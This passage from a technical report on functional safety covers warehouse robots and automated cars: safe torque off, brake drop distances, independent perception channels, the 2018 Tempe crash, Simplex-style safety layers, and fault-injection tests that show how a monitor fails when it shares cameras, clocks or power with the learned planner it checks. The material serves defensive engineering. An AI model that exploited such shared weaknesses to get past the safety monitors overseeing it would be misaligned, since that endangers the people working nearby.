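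The testing company TÜV SÜD assessed the design as generally suitable for SIL 3 and for PL e with Category 3. Texas Instruments sets a PFH target below 10⁻⁷ per hour but leaves the calculation, the beta factor and common-cause failures on the circuit board to the drive's builder. The finished drive has its own rating, which may be lower. For example, SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* gives a rating of SIL 2 for one inverter.

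The figure in a drive's manual does not cover the devices that switch its inputs, so the robot's designer must add their failure rates. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, explain that when a person may be exposed to several hazardous movements at once, adding up the failure probabilities of all the drives can push a function below its required level. Suppose the warehouse robot has six arm joints, a vertical lift and two driven wheels. With a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each STO function, the nine drives total 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly half the SIL 2 limit. Werner and colleagues note that ISO 13849-1 now includes a method that assesses the hazard from each machine part separately.

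The designer should also check how fast STO acts. Texas Instruments specifies 10 milliseconds nominally and 200 at most. The maximum would use up all 200 milliseconds allowed for the sensor, logic and messages in the earlier separation distance calculation.

### Stop categories and safe stop 1

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

- Category 0: the machine removes power from the motors immediately.
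- Category 1: the motors brake under control, and the machine removes their power once they have stopped.
- Category 2: the motors brake under control and keep their power.

STO by itself gives a Category 0 stop. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, STO is meant to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. The warehouse robot's protective distance of 2.68 metres assumed that its base brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds and travels 30 centimetres. With STO alone, the base coasts. If friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it rolls 5.6 metres from a speed of 1.5 metres per second. Gearbox friction might shorten this, but a designer can't use the braking distance of a controlled stop for a robot that only cuts motor torque.

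Safe stop 1 (SS1) gives a Category 1 stop. In the time-controlled version, SS1-t, the drive starts to brake and safe torque off (STO) follows after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues warn that nothing monitors the braking during the delay, so it may fail unnoticed, and a faulty drive could accelerate the motor. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a base moving at 1.5 metres per second that fails to brake travels 75 centimetres before STO acts, and then coasts. If it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it travels 88 centimetres and starts to coast at 2 metres per second.

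In the ramp-monitored version, SS1-r, the drive compares the actual deceleration with a limit and triggers STO if the braking falls short. Werner and colleagues consider this essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose if it becomes unbalanced and a faulty drive speeds it up. A robot also needs ramp monitoring because, if the planner's computer calculates the deceleration and hangs, the base will not brake. The drive should therefore hold the braking ramp itself. Since STO is still the fallback, a heavy base that cannot safely coast also needs mechanical brakes.

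Safe stop 2 gives a Category 2 stop, after which a function called safe operating stop checks that the powered motor stays in position. This suits a machine tool that would lose its place without power. On the warehouse arm, the drive could still produce torque while a person is near.

SEW-Eurodrive warns that, depending on the settings, its drive may restart automatically once the STO inputs return to 24 volts. With automatic restart, if a worker climbs onto a pallet and out of the scanner's plane, the scanner reports a clear area and the planner's next command can move the arm again. A restart should require a person to press a reset button from a place where they can see the area, and the planner should have no way to issue that reset.

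### How far a lifted load drops

ISO 13849-1 normally covers a safety function only up to the element that controls the power, excluding the motor. Werner and colleagues explain that this limit is adequate when a failed motor or brake cannot cause danger. If gravity acts on the load, the designer must include the brake in the analysis.

Robots usually hold raised loads with a brake built into the motor. Beckhoff's *Holding brake* describes a type that uses permanent magnets to close and needs 24 volts to open, so it closes when power fails. Safe brake control (SBC) signals such a brake from a safety-rated output. ABB's *Typical safety functions* lists cranes, hoists and elevators among the machines that need SBC, typically alongside STO.

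Brakes take time to close. Suppose the warehouse arm rides on a vertical lift, and the motor holds up the carriage, arm and box. Safe torque off (STO) removes the motor's torque at once, and the brake closes 0.1 seconds later. Without friction, the load falls 4.9 centimetres from rest in that time and reaches 0.98 metres per second.

The brake must then stop a moving load as well as support its weight. If its maximum force is *k* times the weight, it slows the load at (*k* − 1)*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From a standing start, the total drop after a brake delay *t* is

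*d* = ½*gt*² × *k*/(*k* − 1)

| Brake force compared with the load's weight | Drop from standstill | Drop when already descending at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 10 cm | 21 cm |
| 1.3 times | 21 cm | 47 cm |
| 1.1 times | 54 cm | 1.2 m |
| 1.0 times | Does not stop | Does not stop |

Friction and motor inertia would shorten these distances on a real lift. Halving the brake delay to 0.05 seconds cuts the drop from standstill to a quarter of its length. A brake with a force of 1.3 times the weight would then stop the load within about 5 centimetres.

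A Category 1 stop nearly eliminates the drop because the motor brings the lift to rest and holds it while the brake closes, and STO removes the torque only after that. This overlap between motor and brake also matters at restart. Lenze's *i700 BS* describes a drive that keeps the brake closed for 100 milliseconds after STO ends, so that a suspended load does not sag. However, a drive that has failed or lost power cannot hold the load, so the designer should still keep hands and heads out of the Category 0 drop distance.

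### Brake tests and people under the load

The table also shows why a simple brake test can mislead. In the test described in *Brake testing*, a section of an industrial robot's manual, the user moves each axis to the position where the load on it is greatest, switches the motors off and checks that the axis stays still. A worn brake with a braking force of 1.1 times the load would pass but could let the lift fall more than half a metre in a Category 0 stop.

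DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) recommends a stricter test, in which the brake must hold 1.3 times the load torque. The control system should run this test automatically at least once every eight hours or every shift, with the axis in a position that is safe for the operator. The document also recommends simulating a brake fault at commissioning to check how the control system reacts.

Even this test is static, and DGUV cautions that a brake can pass it and still take slightly longer to stop a moving load. The extra stopping time may be large if the brake has little margin. For example, if a brake holds 1.3 times the load but its sliding friction is 15 per cent lower than its holding friction, it stops the load like a brake that holds 1.1 times the load, and the drop grows from 21 to 54 centimetres. DGUV prefers Category 1 stops for this reason, and because they wear the brakes less.

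DGUV bases the required protection on where people may be:

- If people cannot get beneath the axis, an ordinary holding brake is enough.
- If they may briefly reach under it with their hands or arms, the brake needs the regular test.
- If they cannot avoid staying under it, the axis needs redundant protection against falling, to Category 3 and PL c.

A worker crouching beside a pallet could end up under the raised warehouse arm, so a single tested brake would not be enough unless the scanner keeps people out of the area below the arm. Beckhoff advises against relying on its holding brake alone for a vertical axis and suggests a second brake, a mechanical lock or a counterweight.

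The brake test also needs some independence from the planner. Kollmorgen states that ISO 13849-1 does not allow the test function to run in a standard machine controller. The company benefits from this reading because it sells drives with a built-in safe brake test, but the reasoning is sound for a robot. If the planner's computer both schedules the test and records the result, a fault in that computer could skip the test and still record a pass.

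The planner can also wear out the brakes, because the brake absorbs energy by friction in every Category 0 stop made while the lift is moving. A planner that triggers dozens of stops in a shift, or a congested bus that causes frequent nuisance stops, weakens the protection the robot depends on when the planner makes an error. The safety controller can count these stops and run an extra brake test after a set number.

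### What torque removal and the brakes can still share

STO and the brakes use different physical effects, but they often share electrical and mechanical parts.

| Shared item | How one fault can affect both | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 24-volt supply | Overvoltage damages both STO paths and the brake output | Two independent protection circuits |
| Output module | A fault keeps the STO inputs and the brake line at 24 volts | Separate modules |
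| Relay type | Contacts of identical relays weld under the same switching load | A relay in one path, a transistor switch in the other |
| Wiring | A crushed cable connects the STO and brake wires to a 24-volt wire | Separate cables and test pulses |
| Oil | One leak reaches both brakes on a motor shaft | A second brake away from the motor |
| Gears or belt | A break disconnects the load from the motor and the motor's brake | A brake on the load side |

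Loss of the 24-volt supply is usually a safe failure for the electrical parts, because it removes the torque and closes the brake. But it can be dangerous if the designer relies on the motor to hold the load when the brake fails, because the power cut leaves the worn brake to hold the load alone. Where people stay under an axis, DGUV accepts a holding brake combined with a safety-rated drive only if there is additional protection against a power failure.

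Texas Instruments assumes that the 3.3-volt supply is protected against overvoltage. If a single supply serves both safe torque off (STO) paths, it must have two independent protection circuits. Otherwise, one failed regulator could destroy the switches in both paths.

Wiring deserves more attention on a robot than on most machines. Lenze rules out wiring faults in its safety calculation for cables that run through a duct inside a control cabinet. The warehouse arm's cables bend through moving joints every few seconds, so the designer cannot rule out faults on the same basis. Installers may also make mistakes, such as leaving a temporary bridge that connects both STO inputs to 24 volts after commissioning. Test pulses reveal the bridge because they no longer appear at the inputs, but a drive without test pulses would run with its STO function disabled. A technician should therefore disconnect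 each path separately and confirm that the motor loses torque.

Gears and belts belong in the dependency inventory even though they do not appear on the electrical diagram. DGUV advises designers to make load-carrying parts strong enough to hold twice the load's weight.

### Legged robots

Removing torque from a robot that balances can make it fall. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, up to 1.7 metres from its feet. A real robot's unpowered joints would probably fold, which would shorten its reach but leave the direction of the fall uncontrolled. The separation distance for such a robot should therefore include its height as well as its stopping distance.

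Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, says such a fall could result from a power failure, a defect or a software error, and that the rules for balancing robots are fragmented. He is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that compete with humanoids for factory work, but BSI describes the same gap in the standards. It says that ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around.

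ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, so experts were still commenting on it. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025. Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 gave a target of around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Until the standard is published, the maker of a legged robot must justify the robot's safe state using general standards and its own tests.

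When a robot like Digit sits down before its power is removed, it in effect performs a Category 1 stop, with a change of posture instead of a braking ramp. Such a robot cannot hold still under a safe operating stop because balancing requires continual small joint movements, so the position limits must leave room for them.

Stopping a robot partway through any action may cause trouble, even if the robot cannot fall over. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points, comparing its behaviour with an approved plan and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuators. On the warehouse arm, this test could show that the gripper drops its box if it loses power halfway to the bin.

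### Triggers that need no cameras

Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) calls STO the final link in the safety chain, but STO removes torque only when something triggers it. In the earlier example, where the monitor shared the planner's weakness in difficult images, the accident rate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. An STO function with a PFH of 10⁻⁷ adds less than 0.1 per cent to that rate, so an independent trigger would reduce it far more than a better drive would.

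Several triggers work without the planner's cameras.

| Trigger | What activates it | What it misses | What it may share with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Danger that nobody notices in time | Nothing, if hardwired |
| Joint speed limit | A joint or wheel exceeds a set speed | A slow movement into a person | Position encoder |
| Torque or force limit | The motor or a sensor exceeds a set force | Harm below the limit | Current or force sensors |
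| Bumper | Contact with the base | People whom only the arm touches | Base, battery |
| Laser scanner | A leg or object enters the scan plane | A hand above the plane | Base, battery |

An emergency stop is a useful backup, but it depends on someone noticing the danger. If a worker needs one second to react and reach the button, the base travels 1.5 metres before it starts to slow down. Machinery standards therefore treat emergency stops as a complement to other protection, not a substitute for it.

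With safely limited speed, as ABB describes it, the drive monitors its motor and triggers a stop when the speed exceeds a set limit. The planner cannot override this stop, provided the limit is in the drive's safety settings and the planner cannot change it. The function does not detect people, and Werner and colleagues stress that no single speed is safe for every machine. It may also use the same encoder as the ordinary motor control, so a slipping encoder could report too low a speed to both.

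Safely limited torque reduces the harm a collision can do, but on a vertical axis a descending load can still press on a hand with its full weight while the motor produces no torque. The lift in the worked example could exert 589 newtons this way. After a stop, the brake may keep the hand trapped, so the robot must also give rescuers a way to raise or support the load.

Bumpers react only on contact, so they suit slow robots. At 0.3 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and the same braking as before, the base travels about 4 centimetres after contact, which a thick foam bumper can absorb. At 1.5 metres per second it travels 45 centimetres, and no practical bumper is that deep.

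The scanner is the only trigger in the table that normally responds to a person before contact without anyone having to notice the danger. Its signal can reach the drives through hardwired STO inputs or over the bus. Synapticon's *FSoE*, for example, describes drives that accept STO, SS1, SBC and speed-limit commands as safety messages from an external controller.

For the warehouse arm, a scanner can trigger SS1-r on the base and a Category 1 stop on the lift, while the drives enforce speed limits at all times. These stops do not depend on the planner's cameras. The scanner cannot detect a hand above its scan plane, so the arm needs another safeguard there. If that safeguard is a detector that uses the planner's images, glare can hide the hand from both the detector and the planner. The STO inputs will then stay at 24 volts, and the motors can still produce torque.

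## Building an independent perception channel for automated driving

The warehouse arm can usually stop when its monitor can't confirm that it is safe to continue, but a car on a fast road often can't stop safely. If it halts in its lane, it may be hit from behind, and if it cuts motor power, it still has to steer. A backup system must therefore keep driving for a few seconds after the main software fails, and it needs to detect the road to do so. Developers of automated cars have worked on this problem for longer than most robot builders.

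### Driver, checker and fallback

Most designs have three parts. The main driving software plans the car's path, a simpler checker decides whether the plan is safe, and a fallback takes over if the checker rejects the plan or the main software stops responding. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent, describes a version in which simpler components with a higher integrity level enforce the safety requirements. This version tolerates any failure of the main software, even malicious behaviour.

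Older designs have one driver and one checker, and the checker shuts everything down if the driver misbehaves. Koopman and colleagues add a second pair for reduced operation. The two pairs work together as follows:

1. The main planner proposes a path, and its checker tests it.
2. The fallback planner proposes its own path, for example one that ends at the roadside. A second checker tests whether this path arrived in time and fits the car's current position and speed.
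3. The fallback side sets limits on acceleration, braking and changes of curvature, and the main checker rejects any command outside them.
4. A selector passes on the main command if it is valid, the fallback command if only that is valid, and a default command, such as a stop, if neither is.

The fallback's checker also stores the last valid path, so the car can follow it if the fallback planner fails too, but that path becomes unsafe if someone steps into it.

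Koopman and colleagues reject running the same software on two computers, because one defect would stop both, as happened on Ariane 501. Writing two separate versions would mean developing both to safety-critical standards, and engineers may not know how to do that for even one version in automated driving.

*Independent safety monitoring of an automated driving system* (2025), another patent, puts the checker on its own microcontroller, with a higher integrity rating than the driving computer. Its claims cover robots as well as vehicles. The checker can take over the driving or hand it to a third computer. However, it checks data produced by the driving computer, so it has the same limit as the plausibility checks on a safety island.

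### Splitting an integrity requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Requirements below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management (QM). Under ASIL decomposition, a designer can meet one requirement with two redundant elements and develop one or both to a lower level.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
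|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| C | C + QM, or B + A |
| B | B + QM, or A + A |
| A | A + QM |

Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the designer must show that the two are sufficiently independent through the dependent failure analysis described earlier. Duplicating the same hardware or software is generally not enough. The split leaves the target for random hardware failures unchanged, so two ASIL B elements that replace an ASIL D element must together meet the ASIL D target.

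The D + QM split suits a learned driver because there is no accepted way to develop a large neural network to ASIL D. Developers can treat the network as ordinary software and build the checker to ASIL D. But if the network and the checker use the same camera, the split does not cover the camera, which must also meet ASIL D.

IEC 61508 has a narrower rule. Two sufficiently independent elements developed to one level can together support a claim one level higher against systematic failures. The standard has no equivalent of D + QM, though a designer can leave the planner outside the safety function.

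Both standards cover malfunctions. If a camera network misses a pedestrian while every component works as specified, the failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. A valid ASIL split is therefore no evidence that the two elements will miss different pedestrians.

### What the companies' second channels share

*True Redundancy*, from the Israeli driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describes one perception channel that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own complete model of the car's surroundings, whereas many other developers combine data from all their sensors into one model. Mobileye tests each channel alone in its own fleet of development cars to check that it can drive without the other. In the finished car, the camera channel leads and the radar-lidar channel is the backup.

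This design separates sensing more thoroughly than the others compared here, but it does not rule out every common cause of failure. The description has no information on whether the channels have separate processors. The system also applies the same driving rules, which Mobileye calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to both world models, so a wrong assumption in those rules about how pedestrians move could affect both channels. A buyer should ask whether engineers labelled radar recordings with the objects that cameras had found, because that would link the channels' training data too.

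Mobileye argues that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' miss probabilities, so it needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of hundreds of millions. The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, and that assumption needs testing.

Separate channels can also disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that unnecessary braking triples if the camera, radar or lidar can each trigger the brakes alone. In Mobileye's alternative, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, a guardian checks the primary system's decision, and the car uses the fallback's decision if the guardian rejects the primary's. A failure then requires errors in at least two subsystems, although one cause could still produce both.

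Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs a collision avoidance system in parallel with its main AI software. Zoox's job advertisement *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes software that processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning to detect near-collisions along the car's intended path. The geometric algorithms can find an obstacle without recognising what it is. But the raw data comes from the vehicle's own sensor suite, so dirt or glare on those sensors can affect the parallel software too.

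CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reports that Zoox follows the ISO 26262 process for sensors, computers, actuator controllers and their firmware. Zoox also tests the robotaxi in simulated rare collision scenarios, where it must do at least as well as nominal human drivers. These tests measure the performance of the whole car, so they do not show how often the collision avoidance system misses the same things as the main software.

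Waymo's public safety report describes a second computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. It also lists independent collision avoidance systems that can brake if the main system misses an object. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented a different arrangement, in which an evaluator chooses between a learned end-to-end driving model and a conventional software stack. The conventional stack may avoid some of the learned model's errors, but both could still rely on the same cameras.

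Tesla, the best-known company with a camera-only approach, began selling cars without radar in 2021. Its 2019 driving computer carried two identical chips, but both received images from the same cameras. Overlapping camera views help if dirt covers one lens, but they help less if fog affects every camera.

| Design | Sensors | Processors | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's two channels | Separate | Not stated | Different sensor data; labels may be shared |
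| Zoox's collision avoidance system | Shared suite | Not stated | Geometric part needs none; learned part may share |
| Waymo's backup computer | Not fully stated | Separate | Not stated |
| NVIDIA's two stacks | Probably shared | Not stated | Overlap possible where the conventional stack uses learned perception |
| Camera-only | Shared | Can be duplicated | Usually shared |

Public descriptions of these designs usually cover the sensors but seldom the chips or training sets, which leaves gaps in the table that matter to anyone who wants to copy a design.

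### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

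| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Lidar classifications changed between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; the system predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 | It placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
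| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history and with it the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's three kinds of sensor all fed the same classification and prediction process, so their diversity gave little protection against an error in the software that combined them.

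Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it slowed gradually and left the emergency to the human operator. If the car had instantly reached the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared when 1.2 seconds remained before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at less than 20 miles per hour.

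The operator was the fallback, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017. The car gave no alert when it began to suppress braking, so even an attentive operator would have had to notice the danger herself.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with emergency braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to move clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

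These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, so they are probably optimistic. The car was also travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the upper limit for the system's pedestrian function. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

Uber's engineers switched off Volvo's independent safety layer to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behaviour, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The final report gives two technical reasons. The Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. The Volvo layer thus depended on the main system through the radio spectrum and the brakes, and switching it off removed that dependence.

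Uber addressed both problems before testing resumed in December 2018 by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on priorities for the brakes. It also removed the braking delay, kept each object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 detected Herzberg at 88 metres and braked in time, but Uber had developed that version knowing what had gone wrong.

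### What Synergistic Simplex takes from the learned layer

An independent checker that stops the car too often can fail commercially and tempts engineers to disable it. *Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce false stops without losing the safety guarantee. It extends *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which pairs learned driving software with a safety layer that finds obstacles geometrically in lidar data.

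The geometric detector provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A low obstacle, such as a person lying on the ground, becomes detectable only close to the car. The formula gives the highest speed at which the car can stop in time. Below that speed, if the learned software misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

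Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it can brake for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex takes lane boundaries from the learned software and uses them to sort obstacles into zones. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally discourage this use of unverified information. The original guarantee still holds if the lane detector and the obstacle detector are independent, meaning that neither feeds the other, directly or through other functions. If the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector works, the safety layer still prevents the collision. The safety layer must not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, because one upstream error could corrupt both the detector and the layer that checks it.

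The guarantee does not cover simultaneous failures of lane and obstacle detection. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the probability of an unsafe action is:

| Design | Formula | Example: *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
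|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.51 |

In this invented example, the extra risk that *Synergistic Simplex* describes as marginal is five times the risk under Perception Simplex. This result depends heavily on *f*₃ and on how often both detectors fail together.

The lane and obstacle detectors may well fail together. In the experiments, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. This design satisfies the definition of independence because neither output feeds into the other, but fog or a gap in training could disable both detectors at once. The analysis assumes that every sensor works correctly, so it leaves out sensor failure, the common cause that matters most in layouts A and B.

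The researchers tested the design in the CARLA simulator, running each configuration ten times in daylight without traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed the actions the learned software had taken on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
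| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information removed most of the needless stops in this small test. None of the runs included a lane fault, so they don't measure the risk added by relying on the lane detector. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected car finished the route, because the test ended once emergency braking stopped the car.

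In a second experiment, the safety layer could send obstacle positions to the planner, which could then propose a new path for checking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs because the planner sometimes changed lanes before emergency braking began. Sending information in this direction is safer because the safety layer verifies each new plan and brakes if none passes.

### SPARQ and the effect of a missed object

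Many perception errors are harmless, such as missing a parked car far from the vehicle's path, and a car that stopped for every error would hardly move. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a neural network that judges which errors matter. It receives the scene as the car perceives it, the planned path, and a report from a separate perception monitor that gives the position and speed of a missed road user. It classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical and can choose a better one.

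The researchers trained SPARQ on recorded scenes from Las Vegas, often removing a road user to imitate a missed detection. The planner proposed paths in the incomplete scene, and a slower program scored them in the complete one. The trained network rated about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds.

The researchers compared SPARQ with methods that calculate everywhere the missed road user could go. The table covers the safety-critical plans.

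| Method | Critical plans caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| All positions the road user could reach, with changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Both vehicles steering towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

SPARQ gives far fewer false alarms, but it lets 8 per cent of critical plans through, which is too many for a safety function that has to reduce risk by a factor of 1,000. It could still help the planner avoid demands on the safety function. In the tests, it rejected 96 per cent of the base planner's unsafe plans when nothing was missing from the scene.

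Chakraborty and colleagues assume that another system has already found the missed road user. In their experiments this information came from the recordings, so it was correct by construction. On a real car it would have to come from a perception channel that had not missed the same person. The researchers also leave robustness to new places and driving styles for later work.

### What transfers to robots working beside people

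The Tempe crash supports keeping the safety channel's perception separate from the planner's all the way to the stop decision. If the warehouse arm's scanner and cameras feed one tracker that discards a worker's track whenever their classification changes, the second sensor adds much less protection than expected. The scanner should therefore trigger the stop without relying on the planner's software to classify the object.

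Designers should also resolve conflicts between the two systems before they install the second one. Light from one scanner can interfere with the other scanner, as the radars in Tempe could interfere with each other, and a planner and a safety controller may both command the same drives. The robot's safe torque off overrides any motion command, so it needs no priority rule like the one Uber's brake module lacked.

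The lane zones of Synergistic Simplex, like the muting in the forklift example, use learned perception to decide which detections the safety layer may discount. A monitor could similarly use a planner's floor map to discount a worker standing behind a fixed barrier, but if the map is wrong, the robot ignores someone in its path. Letting learned information slow the robot earlier is safer than letting it cancel a stop.

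The proofs assume that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so they transfer poorly to robots. That assumption fits much motorway driving, but warehouse workers walk towards robots, reach into shelves and crouch. Robot arms also move in three dimensions, without lanes to indicate which obstacles matter.

There is also less experience with automated cars at the distances at which robots work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes a fault in Zoox vehicles that were stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. In rare cases, a vehicle could set off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. Zoox considered the loss of tracking highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving. The warehouse arm often starts and stops next to people, so its designer should test each kind of start with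 someone on the floor beside the base.

Cars need long-range perception for which no simple safety-rated sensor exists. At 45 miles per hour, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 39 metres to stop. The protective field of a safety laser scanner usually reaches less than ten metres, which is more than enough for the warehouse robot's 2.68 metres. The robot's designer can therefore buy a rated sensor, but a car company has to build and validate a second perception system. Robot makers would also struggle to copy the car companies' validation, since they have far less data than Mobileye, which draws its driver-assistance data from billions of miles of driving.

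The case for a full second channel is stronger when stopping does not make the robot safe. A legged robot that has lost its main computer needs a clear patch of floor to sit down on, and an arm holding a heavy box above a worker must move it aside before lowering it. A laser scanner that only reports whether its field is clear can't guide either movement. Such robots need a fallback with its own perception of the surroundings.

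## Testing the claim of independence and retesting after updates

The claim of independence is that no single fault can both send the robot towards a person and keep the safety function from stopping it in time. An assessor can test this by making each shared part in the dependency inventory fail in turn, whether the safety function uses a laser scanner or a full second perception system.

### Forcing each shared part to fail

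For the warehouse arm, the assessor fences off an aisle and puts a person-sized dummy in the robot's path. After a normal run for comparison, the assessor repeats the run with one fault at a time, at full speed and full load. A recorder with its own battery and clock logs the planner's speed commands, the monitor's output, the voltage at the STO inputs and the distance to the dummy.

| Shared part | How to make it fail | Result that refutes the claim |
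|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Cover the lens, smear it with grease, shine a lamp into it | Robot drives at the dummy and the monitor permits it |
| Camera data | Repeat one old frame with fresh time stamps | Monitor still reports a clear aisle after the dummy enters |
| Calibration | Load a camera angle that is wrong by 2 degrees, then 10, then 25 | Robot stops too close to the dummy, or hits it |
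| Power | Dip the supply voltage, then cut it | Monitor resets while the drives keep turning |
| Clock | Stop it, then set it back a few seconds | Monitor accepts old data as new |
| Chip temperature | Block the fan with the planner at full load | Monitor responds later than the separation distance allows |

The calibration test needs several steps because small errors can matter. If the angle is wrong by 10 degrees, a worker 2.68 metres away appears 47 centimetres out of place on the robot's map, possibly behind a shelf.

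A stop counts as a pass even if the monitor has lost the dummy and stops the robot only because it has detected its own fault. If the monitor loses the dummy and the robot avoids it only because the planner steers around it, the assessor should record a failure of the safety function, because the next planner may not do so.

A fault simulated in software must enter before the data splits between planner and monitor, because altering only the planner's copy of an image does not test the monitor. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulation that the entry point can greatly change the result. Corrupting the arm position reported to a planner did not change its success rate, but similar noise in the controller's own estimate of the position, with an error of 2 centimetres, cut success from 96 to 47 per cent.

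Some faults have different effects from run to run, so the assessor needs to repeat the tests. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for a learned detector's misses, 300 forced freezes of the camera stream without a joint failure show that fewer than about one freeze in 100 causes a joint failure. If the stream freezes once in 10,000 hours, the rate of joint failures from this cause is then below 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing this by waiting for natural freezes would take three million hours. This method needs a reliable estimate of how often the stream freezes, and it covers only the faults that someone thought to list.

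### Published fault-injection campaigns

Published test campaigns help an assessor choose which faults to force, and when. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), Suh, Han and colleagues blacked out or froze one of the two cameras that guided simulated robot arms. The planners were π0.5 and GR00T, both vision-language-action models. The table gives the share of episodes for π0.5 when the fault affected the wrist camera from the start.

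| Outcome | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95% | 21% | 0% |
| Moved other objects | 2% | 5% | 43% |
| Pressed with more than 100 newtons for several steps | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Exceeded a joint speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38% |

A frozen image did far more damage than a black one, but the damage took longer to appear. For about a second after the wrist camera froze, the planners' movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal, so a test that ended then would not detect the problem. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the commands bore almost no relation to the normal ones.

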